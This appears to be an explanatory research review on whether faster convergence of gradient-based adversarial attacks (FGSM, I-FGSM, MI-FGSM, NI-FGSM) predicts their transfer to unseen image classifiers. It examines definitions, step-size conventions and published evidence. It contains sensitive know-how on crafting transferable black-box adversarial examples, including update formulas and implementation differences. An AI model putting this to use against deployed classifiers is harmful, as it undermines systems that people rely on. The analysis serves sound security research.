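# Does faster convergence of an attack's optimiser predict better transfer of adversarial examples across models?

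## What do "convergence" and "transfer" mean for an adversarial attack?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Many adversarial examples also fool models that were not used to make them, which researchers call transfer. Transfer matters for security because an attacker who cannot see inside a classifier (the target model) can build the example on a model of their own (the surrogate model) and then submit it to the target. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) attributes transfer to different models learning similar decision boundaries around a given image.

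To make the example, the attacker runs an optimiser, which changes the image step by step to raise the surrogate's error. Several papers have borrowed faster optimisers from neural network training, such as momentum, which accumulates past gradients, and Nesterov's method, which adds a look-ahead step, and have reported better transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of over a hundred attacks, concludes from such papers that an optimiser's convergence rate is "positively correlated to the transferability" of its examples. The benchmark's tables give success rates but no convergence rates. The literature uses both "convergence" and "transfer" in more than one way, so both need definitions before anyone can check the claim.

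### The attack as an optimisation problem

Take an image x with correct label y. The surrogate loss J(x, y) measures how badly the surrogate does on that label. It is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01 the loss is about 4.6. The attacker looks for an altered image x_adv that solves

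maximise J(x_adv, y), subject to |x_adv,i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. Authors usually set it to 8 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The allowed images fill a box centred on x, with sides 2ε long and one dimension for each pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, so the attacker cannot search the box exhaustively and instead follows the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases.

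The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget ε, up where the loss gradient is positive and down where it is negative. This is the exact solution when the loss is a linear function of the pixels. In that case, a change δ raises the loss by the sum of gradient times change over all pixels. Under the limit |δ_i| ≤ ε, that sum is largest when each δ_i equals ε times the sign of the gradient at that pixel. The loss of a real network is not linear within this limit, so the gradient at x becomes a poor guide further from x.

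The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh after each one:

x_0 = x, and x_{t+1} = Clip( x_t + α · sign(∇J(x_t, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Clip moves any pixel outside the box to the nearest edge. The update is a sign step, which moves every pixel by the same amount regardless of the size of its gradient. A run of T steps requires T gradient evaluations, each a forward and backward pass through the network.

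Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but starts at a random point in the box rather than at x. It is called descent, even though the attack increases the loss, because the method comes from minimisation problems. The momentum attacks keep the same box and sign step and change only the gradient whose sign they take.

All of these attacks are untargeted, so they succeed if the model predicts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to predict one particular wrong label and lowers the loss for that label instead.

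### Two ways to count transfer

White-box success is the share of examples that fool the surrogate, and transfer success is the share that fool a target model. The two can differ widely. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM fooled its surrogate, a ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images, but the same images fooled an Inception-v3 only 17.7% of the time.

"Share" hides a choice of denominator. Wang and colleagues divide by all the adversarial images that an attack produced, whether or not they fooled the surrogate. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define the rate differently. They count the P examples that fooled the surrogate, then the Q among these that also fooled the target, and report Q/P. An invented case with 100 images shows how much can turn on this:

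| Attack | Fool the surrogate | Fool both models | Fool the target | Rate over all images | Rate over surrogate successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 60 | 33 | 36 | 36% | 55% |
| Ten steps | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40% | 40% |

The ten-step attack has the higher transfer rate over all images (40% to 36%), but the one-step attack has the higher rate over surrogate successes (55% to 40%). The one-step attack's 60 surrogate successes are presumably the easy cases, images near a boundary that many models share. The ten-step attack also fools the surrogate on the 40 hard images, which seldom transfer and so lower its average.

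*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports transfer rates both over the examples that fooled the surrogate and over all 1,000 images. Between two copies of Inception v3 that differed in their random starting weights, with ε = 16, FGSM transferred 56% of its surrogate successes and the basic iterative attack (an older name for I-FGSM) transferred 46%. Over all images, the figures were 52% and 51%. For the other pairs of models, FGSM usually still led over all images, but mostly by a smaller margin. The choice of denominator therefore explains only part of the well-known finding that iterative attacks transfer worse than one-step attacks.

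The count over all images is also flawed, because it includes as successes images that the target would have misclassified anyway. In the same paper, a third attack, which pushes each image towards the label that the surrogate rates least likely, transferred 13% of the time over surrogate successes and 32% over all images. Most of this odd gap probably arises because Inception v3 misclassified about 22% of clean images. Later authors mostly avoid the problem by choosing images that their models classify correctly.

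The count over all images is better for comparing optimisers. A faster optimiser fools the surrogate on more images within a given number of steps, so dividing by surrogate successes penalises it for its extra successes. Here, "transfer success" means the count over all images unless stated otherwise. The two counts are nearly equal once white-box success is near 100%, as it is for most attacks of ten steps or more.

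### Four things that papers call faster convergence

In optimisation theory, convergence speed is described by a proved bound on how quickly the error shrinks as the number of steps grows. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proves such a bound for a momentum attack whose step sizes can only shrink. If the loss is concave over the box (shaped like a single dome), the gap between the highest loss in the box and the loss at the average of the points visited is at most a constant divided by √T, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves a related bound for AdaMI, an attack that scales each pixel's momentum by a running average of its past size instead of taking the sign. A network's loss is not concave in general. Both papers argue that the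 box is small enough to treat the loss as concave there, but they assume this rather than measure it. A proved rate also limits only the worst-case error, so it does not determine which of two attacks will be ahead on a given image after ten steps.

A more direct measure is the surrogate loss gained per step. Plotting J(x_t, y) against t for two optimisers run on the same images shows which one raises the loss faster. In the 2025 paper by Tao and colleagues, such a plot shows AdaMI raising it faster than the momentum attack MI-FGSM. This measure is the closest of the four to what people usually mean by a fast optimiser, and it requires only the surrogate.

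Other comparisons count the steps needed for white-box success, which ignores most of the loss curve. An image counts as a success once the correct label is no longer the top prediction. This can happen at a loss of around 0.7, when the label's probability has dropped to about a half. If the optimiser then drives that probability down to 0.0001, the loss rises to 9.2 but the success count stays the same. White-box success also saturates. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where the standard setting is ten steps, every multi-step attack in the gradient-based group fooled the surrogate at least 95.5% of the time, while success on Inception-v3 ranged from 17.7% to 91.4%. White-box success varied too little to account for such large differences in transfer. It could separate optimisers only at very small numbers of steps, before it reaches its ceiling.

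In the last usage, faster convergence means needing fewer steps to reach a given transfer success. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, made examples on Inception-v3 with 4 to 16 steps and tried them on two other networks. Their Nesterov attack, NI-FGSM, had higher success than MI-FGSM at every number of steps. They also describe this result as NI-FGSM needing fewer steps to reach the same success, and conclude that looking ahead accelerates the attack.

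If an attack's speed is measured by how few steps it needs to reach a given transfer success rate, faster convergence and better transfer are the same observation. Suppose that NI-FGSM reaches 50% transfer success at 8 steps, where MI-FGSM has 45%, and that MI-FGSM reaches 50% only at 12. NI-FGSM then transfers better by 5 points at step 8 and reaches 50% 4 steps sooner. Whenever one rising curve of transfer success against steps lies above another, the higher curve is also the faster one, whatever happens to the surrogate loss. An attack could increase that loss slowly and still count as faster because it perturbs features that many models share. Independent evidence that convergence predicts transfer therefore has to measure speed on the surrogate alone, because a plot of transfer success already includes the outcome to be predicted.

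### Why the number of steps changes the step size

Plots of success against number of iterations have another trap, which comes from the usual choice of α. To keep the image inside the box, an attacker can clip it after each step or, as Dong and colleagues note, simply set α = ε/T. A pixel that moves by ε/T at each of T steps cannot travel further than ε, so clipping to the box becomes unnecessary. Most later papers follow this convention. Under it, an attacker who changes the number of steps changes the size of every step as well. For ε = 16:

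| Steps in the run (T) | Step size (α) | Farthest a pixel can be after 4 steps | Farthest at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 16 |
| 16 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Each point on a success curve comes from a separate, finished attack with its own step size. The attack at T = 4 may have used the whole budget, whereas stopping the 16-step run after its fourth step would leave every pixel within a quarter of the budget from its starting value. If success falls between T = 4 and T = 16, the cause could be the extra gradient evaluations or the smaller steps, and the curve alone does not show which. A plot of J(x_t, y) against t within one run has a fixed step size, and its horizontal axis shows progress through that run. The two kinds of plot look alike, and authors often label both horizontal axes "iterations".

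Tao and colleagues complain that an attacker who wants to try a different number of steps has to start over, because the step size depends on the total. Kurakin and colleagues instead kept the step size α at 1 and set the number of steps from the budget ε, which gives 20 steps for ε = 16. They used clipping to keep the image within ε of the original. An attacker could stop such a run at any step and have the same image that a run planned for that length would produce.

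It is not always clear which convention a paper used. The algorithm in the paper by Lin and colleagues sets α = ε/T, so the step size should fall from 4 to 1 as their number of steps rises from 4 to 16. But their list of settings gives 16 steps with α = 1.6, which is the algorithm's step size for 10 steps. Either one of the numbers is a mistake or the step size did not follow the algorithm.

The convention also affects how much of the budget an attack uses. A pixel reaches the edge of the box only if its sign stays the same at every step. If k of the T steps go against the rest, the pixel ends ε(1 − 2k/T) from where it began. With ε = 16, T = 10 and three contrary steps, that is 6.4. Two optimisers with the same ε can therefore produce perturbations of quite different sizes, and the one whose signs flip less will produce the larger one. Kurakin and colleagues found that transfer rises with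 the size of the budget, so a steadier optimiser may transfer better partly because its perturbations are larger.

### A form of the claim that evidence can test

The claim that faster convergence predicts better transfer means that, among optimisers given the same surrogate, perturbation budget and number of gradient evaluations, those that raise the surrogate loss sooner have higher transfer success.

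Each condition prevents a misleading comparison. The claim holds the number of gradient evaluations fixed, rather than the number of steps, because some attacks use far more computation per step than others. When Tao and colleagues timed ten-step attacks on the same network, MI-FGSM took 20.9 seconds and NCS, which samples many neighbouring images at each step, took 288.4. An attack that computes more gradients per step may raise the loss faster per step but more slowly per gradient. For much the same reason, Wang and colleagues ask authors to report how much computation their attacks use.

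The optimisers being compared must also maximise the same loss. Some attacks average the loss over resized or shifted copies of the image, so they maximise a different function. If such an attack transfers better, the reason may be the different function rather than faster convergence.

The claim is about different optimisers compared at equal effort, not about whether one optimiser does better the longer it runs. Evidence about longer runs is still relevant, because a longer run, like a faster optimiser, usually reaches a higher surrogate loss. If that extra loss comes from features that only the surrogate uses, which researchers call overfitting to the surrogate, a faster optimiser should overfit earlier.

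Finally, the claim concerns a tendency, so a single fast optimiser with poor transfer would not refute it. The claim would lose support if, across a group of optimisers matched in the ways just listed, ranking by surrogate loss did little or nothing to predict ranking by transfer success. Testing this requires measuring each optimiser's loss curve on the surrogate and its success rate on the targets.

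## How are momentum and Nesterov's look-ahead meant to speed up an attack?

Momentum and Nesterov's look-ahead are much older than adversarial examples. Boris Polyak introduced heavy-ball momentum in 1964 and Yurii Nesterov published his method in 1983, both to speed up the search for the lowest or highest point of a smooth function. Each improves on gradient ascent, the plainest way to climb:

x_{t+1} = x_t + α∇J(x_t).

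Here each coordinate moves in proportion to its own gradient, so the steps get shorter as the slope flattens near the peak. I-FGSM's steps stay the same length everywhere because it uses only the gradient's sign.

### The classical methods and their rates

Gradient ascent is slow when the function is much steeper in one direction than in another. A long step overshoots the peak in the steep direction, while a step short enough to avoid this makes little progress in the shallow one. Heavy-ball momentum adds a velocity v, which starts at zero:

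v_{t+1} = μv_t + α∇J(x_t), and x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}.

The decay factor μ, usually between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the last move that carries over into the next. In the steep direction, successive gradients tend to point opposite ways and partly cancel inside v. In the shallow direction, they tend to point the same way and add up, so the steps get longer and the attack progresses faster. If the gradient stays constant, the steps grow to 1/(1 − μ) times their original length, which is ten times for μ = 0.9.

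Nesterov's method changes only the point at which the gradient is taken:

v_{t+1} = μv_t + α∇J(x_t + μv_t), and x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}.

Nesterov's method takes the gradient at x_t + μv_t, the point the search would reach on its old velocity alone. If that point lies beyond the peak, the gradient there already points back, so the search corrects itself a step earlier than it would with heavy-ball momentum.

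The classical rates apply when J is concave and its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Let R be the distance from the starting point to the peak. After t steps, gradient ascent with α = 1/L is at most LR²/(2t) below the maximum. Nesterov's method is at most 2LR²/(t + 1)² below it, if μ rises towards 1 on a set schedule. These rates are written O(1/t) and O(1/t²). Doubling the number of steps halves the first bound and roughly quarters the second. Nesterov's bound is about 25 times smaller at 100 steps, but only about three times smaller at ten steps, the usual length of an attack. Heavy-ball has no O(1/t²) guarantee for this whole class of functions, and the classic argument for its speed assumes that J is quadratic.

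A small quadratic shows how heavy-ball gains its advantage. Let

J = J_max − ½(a² + 25b²),

where a and b are the distances from the peak in a shallow and a steep direction. The curvature is 25 times greater in the steep direction, so the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is 25. A step of gradient ascent multiplies a by 1 − α and b by 1 − 25α. The best compromise is α = 1/13, which makes the two factors 12/13 and −12/13, so the distance to the peak shrinks by a factor of about 0.92 per step. For heavy-ball, the settings with the best long-run rate are α = 1/9 and μ = 4/9, and the factor per step approaches 2/3, or 0.67. Ten steps at those factors would leave 45% of the original distance for gradient ascent and 1.7% for heavy-ball.

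The 0.67 is an asymptotic factor, however, and ten steps are too few to reach it. Starting from a = b = 1 with no velocity, heavy-ball follows a_t = (1 + t/3)(2/3)^t and b_t = (1 + 5t/3)(−2/3)^t exactly. The terms in brackets grow with t and delay the benefit. The gap to the maximum, as a share of its starting value, develops as follows:

| Steps | Gradient ascent | Heavy-ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 307% |
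| 5 | 45% | 146% |
| 10 | 20% | 9% |
| 20 | 4% | 0.01% |

Heavy-ball first overshoots in the steep direction, which triples the gap, and it overtakes gradient ascent only at the ninth step. A smaller step size would help it early on, and a different starting point would change the numbers. But a ten-step attack stops at about the point where momentum's classical advantage begins in this example, so even in this textbook setting, the better long-run rate would be a poor guide to which attack is ahead after ten steps.

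### How the two attacks use them

MI-FGSM, the momentum attack by Dong and colleagues, starts with an accumulated gradient g_0 = 0 and repeats two lines:

g_{t+1} = μg_t + ∇J(x_t, y) / ‖∇J(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1}).

The first line adds the new gradient to the old total. The attack first divides the new gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, because raw gradients vary greatly in size between steps and one very large gradient could otherwise outweigh all the others. The second line applies the usual sign step to the accumulated gradient. With μ = 0, the attack reduces to I-FGSM. With μ = 1, the setting Dong and colleagues use, g is the plain sum of all the normalised gradients so far.

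Suppose one pixel's normalised gradients over four steps are 3, −1, −1 and 2 in some common unit. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down, down and up, so it ends where it began. In MI-FGSM with μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 1 and 3, which are all positive, so the pixel moves up four times. With α = 1.6, it ends 6.4 intensity levels above its starting value.

NI-FGSM, by Lin and colleagues, adds a line before these two:

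x_nes = x_t + α · μ · g_t

g_{t+1} = μg_t + ∇J(x_nes, y) / ‖∇J(x_nes, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = Clip( x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1}) ).

The attack computes the gradient at x_nes and then takes the step from x_t. The look-ahead needs no extra gradient evaluation, because the gradient at x_nes replaces the one at x_t.

### The analogy with training

None of this yet explains why a faster climb on the surrogate should help against a different model. Both groups of authors answer with an analogy to the training of a neural network:

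| Training a network | Making an adversarial example |
|---|---|
| The optimiser adjusts the weights | The optimiser adjusts the pixels |
| Training data | Surrogate model |
| Test data | Target models |
| Generalisation to new data | Transfer to new models |

Dong and colleagues note that momentum and additional training data usually improve a network's generalisation, and infer that momentum and additional surrogate models should improve transfer. Lin and colleagues take the same view and look for other training methods to use in attacks. They choose Nesterov's method because it improves convergence in training, and expect its look-ahead to help an attack escape poor local maxima "easier and faster".

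The analogy with training is a sensible way to find candidate methods, but it does not show whether speed helps transfer. Attacking a single surrogate corresponds to training on a single data point. Few people would expect a network trained that way to generalise better because its optimiser reached a low training loss sooner. They would worry about overfitting and might stop early. The same analogy can therefore support slowing an attack down. It favours a fast optimiser only if speed comes with another benefit, such as reaching a better solution.

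Dong and colleagues propose such a link. They argue that I-FGSM moves greedily, falls into a poor local maximum and overfits to the surrogate, while momentum carries the image past such maxima. They connect these maxima with small regions around an image where the surrogate is wrong but other models are not. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) still describe momentum as a way for the attack to escape local optima.

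This account uses "poor" in two senses. In optimisation, a local maximum is poor if its loss is low compared with the best available. For transfer, a region is poor if other models do not share it, even if the surrogate loss there is very high. Momentum may help an optimiser leave a maximum with low loss, but nothing about how it works steers the optimiser towards regions that other models share.

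The classical convergence rates don't support the claim that momentum helps an attack escape local maxima, because they hold for concave functions, where every local maximum is also the global one. Reaching a given maximum sooner and reaching a different maximum are separate benefits, and an experiment could find one without the other.

### What the sign step does to the theory

The attacks also differ from the methods they are named after, because their updates are sign-based. Tao, Bao and colleagues (2023) compare the two sets of updates in *Adapting Step-size* and conclude that it is unclear whether the sign-based versions still converge faster or avoid local optima, even for convex problems (equivalent to the concave ones here with the sign of the objective reversed).

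They show that I-FGSM is a special case of AdaGrad, a training method that divides each coordinate's gradient by the square root of an average of its past squared gradients. A coordinate with consistently large gradients therefore takes relatively shorter steps. If the average covers only the current gradient, with suitable scaling, the division turns every non-zero gradient into plus or minus one. Each pixel then has its own step size, α divided by the absolute value of its gradient, which changes at every step.

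Taking the sign of the gradient changes the step's direction as well as its length. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve centred on zero, the sign vector points about 37 degrees away from the gradient. A small enough sign step still raises the loss, and it is the best step when the only limit is on how far each pixel may move, which is the reasoning behind FGSM. But the usual convergence proofs for gradient ascent and heavy-ball assume steps proportional to the gradient, so their rates do not apply to sign steps.

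Heavy-ball momentum is fast because its steps get longer when successive gradients agree. MI-FGSM uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient, so a pixel moves by α whether that gradient is large or small, and momentum can change the direction of a move but not lengthen it. The sign step also removes some of the problem that momentum was invented to solve. In the quadratic example, if a and b were two pixels, sign steps of 0.1 would carry both to the peak in ten steps, despite the 25-fold difference in curvature. This works so well because the steep and shallow directions line up with the pixels, which they may not do in a real network.

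Second, the steps do not shrink near a peak. With steps of 0.15 instead of 0.1, each pixel would eventually keep jumping between 0.1 on one side of the peak and 0.05 on the other. An attack with a fixed α can therefore get close to a maximum inside the box without ever settling on it. Later work proves that sign steps can fail to converge.

Setting μ = 1 takes the attack further from the theory. On a quadratic, ordinary heavy-ball with μ = 1 has no damping, so it swings back and forth around the peak and never settles. Nesterov's O(1/t²) schedule raises μ towards 1 only gradually. *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks* (Long, Tao and colleagues) also contrasts the constant momentum of sign attacks with momentum that varies over time.

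Suppose an image has a single pixel, which starts 2.5 steps below its best value. I-FGSM crosses that value on the third step and then stays within half a step of it. In MI-FGSM with μ = 1, the accumulated gradient has reached 3 by the time the pixel crosses, and it takes three opposing gradients to cancel this. The pixel continues to 2.5 steps above its best value, pauses, and then returns to where it started, so momentum makes convergence worse here. Real images have hundreds of thousands of interacting pixels, and the loss is often still rising at the edge of the box, where an overshoot does no harm. Even so, Dong and colleagues found that transfer peaked at around μ = 1, which is a poor choice for converging quickly to the peak of a quadratic. Classical acceleration is therefore unlikely to explain why that value is good for transfer.

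### Fewer reversals and larger perturbations

Momentum may help for a simpler reason. It averages out brief changes in the gradient's sign, which can prevent some of the reversed steps that leave a pixel short of its budget. In the earlier example, three reversals in ten steps left the pixel at 6.4 levels instead of 16. If each sign in that example were a coin flip, the pixel would end about 3.9 levels from where it started, on average.

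Dong and colleagues found that successive updates point in more similar directions in MI-FGSM than in I-FGSM, and suggest that the resulting increase in the perturbation's L2 norm may help transfer. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes, so it gives extra weight to large changes. A pixel changed by 16 adds 256 to the sum, while one changed by 6.4 adds about 41.

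Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, measured how much of the budget five attacks use, including MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM. With ε = 16 and ten steps, each attack changed pixels by an average of between 10 and 11 levels. A pixel with one reversed step ends at 12.8, and a pixel with two ends at 9.6. So even with momentum, these attacks covered about a third less than the maximum distance because of reversals. Because all five use momentum, the measurement does not show how much adding momentum to I-FGSM enlarges the perturbation.

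To find the cause of the shortfall, Zhu and colleagues looked at MI-FGSM and Admix, an attack that mixes in other images. More than 95% of pixels kept changing until the end of the run, so pixels stopping early does not explain the shortfall. They also report that more than half of the signs were still changing at the end. That rate cannot have held throughout, because if half the pixels had reversed at random at every step, the average change would have been close to the coin-flip figure of 3.9. The actual average is consistent with the sign changes only if most pixels moved steadily at first and began to reverse later, or if "sign change" means something other than a reversed step.

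Unlike the account above, Zhu and colleagues argue that a pixel that keeps switching direction is probably near its best value, and that the fixed step is too long for it to get closer. Their attack therefore shortens a pixel's step each time the sign of its accumulated gradient flips. On this view, some reversals happen because the search is near a maximum, and pushing every pixel to the edge of the box would not necessarily raise the loss.

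### How far ahead does NI-FGSM look?

Nesterov's method looks ahead by μ times the last move, so the look-ahead is of the same order as a step. In a sign attack with μ = 1, the equivalent would be a jump of α = 1.6 levels in every pixel. NI-FGSM uses the accumulated gradient g_t instead of the last move, so the length of its jump depends entirely on how the attack scales its gradients.

The published formula divides each gradient by its L1 norm, so the absolute values of its entries sum to 1. Inception-v3, the surrogate in many of these experiments, takes inputs of 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so the average entry has an absolute value of about 0.0000037. The first step has no look-ahead, because g_0 = 0. Before the second step, the average jump is 1.6 times 0.0000037, or about 0.000006 of an intensity level. With μ = 1, the absolute values in the accumulated gradient can sum to at most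 9 before the tenth step, so the average jump is at most about 0.00005 of a level. Even a pixel whose accumulated gradient was a thousand times the average would move by only about 0.05 of a level.

A jump this small hardly changes the gradient, so the signs could differ from those of MI-FGSM mainly at pixels whose accumulated gradient is already close to zero. The formula as printed is therefore effectively MI-FGSM, apart from any small differences that build up over later steps.

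If the code divides by the mean absolute value instead of the sum, every normalised gradient is 268,203 times larger. The average jump before the second step is 1.6 levels, the same as a normal step. By the tenth step it can reach 14.4 levels if all the gradients agree, or about 5 if they are unrelated. A pixel with several times the average gradient can jump far outside the box. This version does look ahead, but late in the run it may reach much further than Nesterov's method would.

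Public implementations differ on this point:

| Implementation | Divides the gradient by | Average look-ahead before the second step, for α = 1.6 and 268,203 values |
|---|---|---|
| ARES | Sum of absolute values | 0.000006 levels |
| Torchattacks | Mean absolute value | 1.6 levels |

The ARES figure comes from THU-ML's *Source code for ares.attack.si_ni_fgsm*, which follows the printed formula. Torchattacks, another attack library, uses the mean and does not clip the look-ahead point to the box. Lin and colleagues ran their experiments with different code. They report that NI-FGSM transfers better than MI-FGSM. This would be surprising if the two attacks had followed almost the same path, so their experiments may well have used a larger jump than the formula gives.

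The choice of divisor does not affect MI-FGSM, because it only scales the normalised gradients, and therefore their running total, by a constant that the sign step discards. In NI-FGSM, that constant also scales the look-ahead distance, so two researchers who run NI-FGSM with the same ε, α and μ may be testing different optimisers.

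## What evidence do the momentum and Nesterov papers give?

The papers that introduced momentum and Nesterov's method to adversarial attacks report many measurements of transfer success but very few of convergence speed. They show convincingly that momentum roughly doubles I-FGSM's transfer success between ordinary image classifiers. It is much less clear whether momentum does this by making the optimiser faster, because most of the attacks they compare do almost equally well on the surrogate model.

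### Momentum against plain iteration

Dong and colleagues took 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used only images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. With ε = 16, ten iterations for the iterative attacks and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the success rates were:

| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
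|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" repeats the test with three other surrogates. Across all twelve pairs of ordinary networks, MI-FGSM's transfer success rate was 1.8 to 3 times I-FGSM's. The two attacks' white-box success rates never differed by more than 0.1 percentage points.

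"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" then varied the number of iterations from 1 to 10, again on Inception-v3. With one iteration, both attacks are the same as FGSM. As the number rose, I-FGSM's transfer gradually fell while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Both attacks used a step size of ε/T, where T is the number of iterations, so the shrinking steps cannot explain the gap between them. Their white-box success curves overlapped throughout. If speed means the number of steps needed to fool the surrogate, the two attacks were equally fast, but MI-FGSM transferred about twice as well.

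Another of their experiments fixed the step size at 1 and raised ε from 1 to 40, so the number of iterations grew in proportion. The success rate against ResNet-152 rose roughly linearly with ε for both attacks, and faster for MI-FGSM. Momentum's advantage therefore does not depend on setting the step size to ε/T.

Dong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, averaged it over the 1,000 images, and concluded that momentum steadies the updates. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For sign steps, it equals the share of pixels that keep their direction minus the share that reverse, so a value of 0.8 means that 10% of pixels reversed. Dong and colleagues take MI-FGSM's higher similarity as support for their account of how momentum helps the attack escape poor local maxima.

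The higher similarity between successive steps is weak evidence that MI-FGSM reaches a better maximum, or reaches one sooner, because momentum would raise the similarity even if the gradients were useless. If every gradient were independent random noise, successive I-FGSM steps would have an average similarity of 0. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 adds each new gradient to a running total, so its average similarity would be about 0.5 for the first pair of steps and about 0.8 for the last pair in a ten-step run. The measurement therefore confirms only that momentum steadies the attack.

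Later figures from Tao and colleagues' 2025 paper on AdaMI lend support to the alternative explanation, that steadier steps help by enlarging the perturbation. They report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of clean and altered images differ inside a neural network. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate and an ε of 8, I-FGSM had an FID of 11.7 and a success rate of 20.6% on Inception-v3, while MI-FGSM had an FID of 30.3 and a success rate of 36.8%. Momentum therefore changed the images considerably more within the same budget, which may explain some of the extra transfer.

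*Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (2021) examines seven attacks, including momentum and Nesterov versions, whose optimisers produce perturbations with distinctly different L2 norms. It also describes momentum as converging faster and oscillating less. If a steadier optimiser both converges faster and makes larger perturbations, comparing success rates cannot separate the effect of convergence speed from that of perturbation size.

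An appendix experiment by Dong and colleagues rules out the explanation that the gain is a peculiarity of the sign step. They limited the L2 norm of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, and scaled the accumulated gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign. When they attacked six networks at once and used Inception-v3 as the target, momentum raised success from 65.3% to 89.7%. But steps of fixed length still add up to a larger perturbation when they point the same way, so larger perturbations could also explain this result.

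### The original test of Nesterov's look-ahead

Lin and colleagues introduced NI-FGSM alongside a method that averages the gradient over copies of the image with their pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Their largest comparisons combine the two methods, so they do not isolate the effect of the look-ahead. Adding the scaled copies to NI-FGSM raised the success rate from 52.6% to 76.0% for adversarial examples made on Inception-v3 and tested on Inception-v4.

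The direct evidence for the look-ahead is therefore the plot in which NI-FGSM outperforms MI-FGSM at every number of iterations from 4 to 16, again with 1,000 ImageNet images and ε = 16. In their survey, Gu and colleagues repeat the explanation that looking ahead helps the attack escape poor local maxima "easier and faster", but they attribute this argument to the NI-FGSM paper.

Testing that explanation would require surrogate loss curves. Lin and colleagues publish none for the two attacks, and neither do Dong and colleagues in their main text. Neither group reports a correlation coefficient between any measure of convergence speed and transfer success. White-box success is close to 100% for both attacks, so it can't substitute for the loss curves.

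The settings of 16 iterations and α = 1.6 don't match, and the 16 is probably a misprint for 10. Lin and colleagues say they follow the settings of Dong and colleagues, who used ten iterations. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, reports results for NI-FGSM with ten iterations. Its figures are almost the same, with 51.9% instead of 52.6% on Inception-v4 and 41.0% in both papers on ResNet-101.

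The step size used for the plot is unclear. If it stayed at 1.6, a four-iteration attack could move a pixel by at most 6.4 of the allowed 16 levels, and part of any rise in the curves would come from larger perturbations. Comparing the attacks at the same number of iterations would still be fair. But if NI-FGSM needs fewer iterations for the same success, it would then also need a smaller perturbation, which is a different advantage from speed.

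### Later comparisons of the two attacks

Several groups have since compared NI-FGSM with MI-FGSM. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021) and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Through Adaptive-Learning-Rate with Data Augmentation Mechanism* (Bao, Tao and Tao, 2024) used the same four surrogates, with ε = 16 and ten iterations. From Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, Bao and colleagues measured transfer success rates of 52.1% for NI-FGSM and 44.1% for MI-FGSM. Both groups also tested the examples on three adversarially trained networks, which had seen adversarial examples during training and are harder to fool.

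The table gives NI-FGSM's transfer success minus MI-FGSM's, averaged over surrogate-target pairs. The last two rows come from the 2025 paper by Tao and colleagues, who used ε = 8.

| Source | Surrogate | Targets | Average difference | Pairs in which NI-FGSM was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and He | Four networks in turn | Ordinary | +5.3 points | 11 of 12 |
| Wang and He | Four networks in turn | Adversarially trained | −0.6 points | 3 of 12 |
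| Bao and colleagues | Four networks in turn | Ordinary | +5.4 points | 12 of 12 |
| Bao and colleagues | Four networks in turn | Adversarially trained | −0.8 points | 0 of 12 |
| Tao and colleagues | ResNet-34 | Ordinary | +0.9 points | 7 of 7 |
| Tao and colleagues | Three networks at once | ResNet-101 | −2.7 points | 0 of 1 |

The advantage on ordinary networks is consistent, but the results are not fully independent. Bao and colleagues used the same images as Lin and colleagues. Wang and He used the same four surrogates, and their paper shares an author, He, with the NI-FGSM paper.

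With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, NI-FGSM's advantage over MI-FGSM shrinks to about one percentage point. On Inception-v3, for example, NI-FGSM reached 38.1% and MI-FGSM 36.8%. The smaller budget and the different networks may explain the smaller advantage. The code may also explain it, since the look-ahead can be negligible or large depending on how an implementation scales the gradient.

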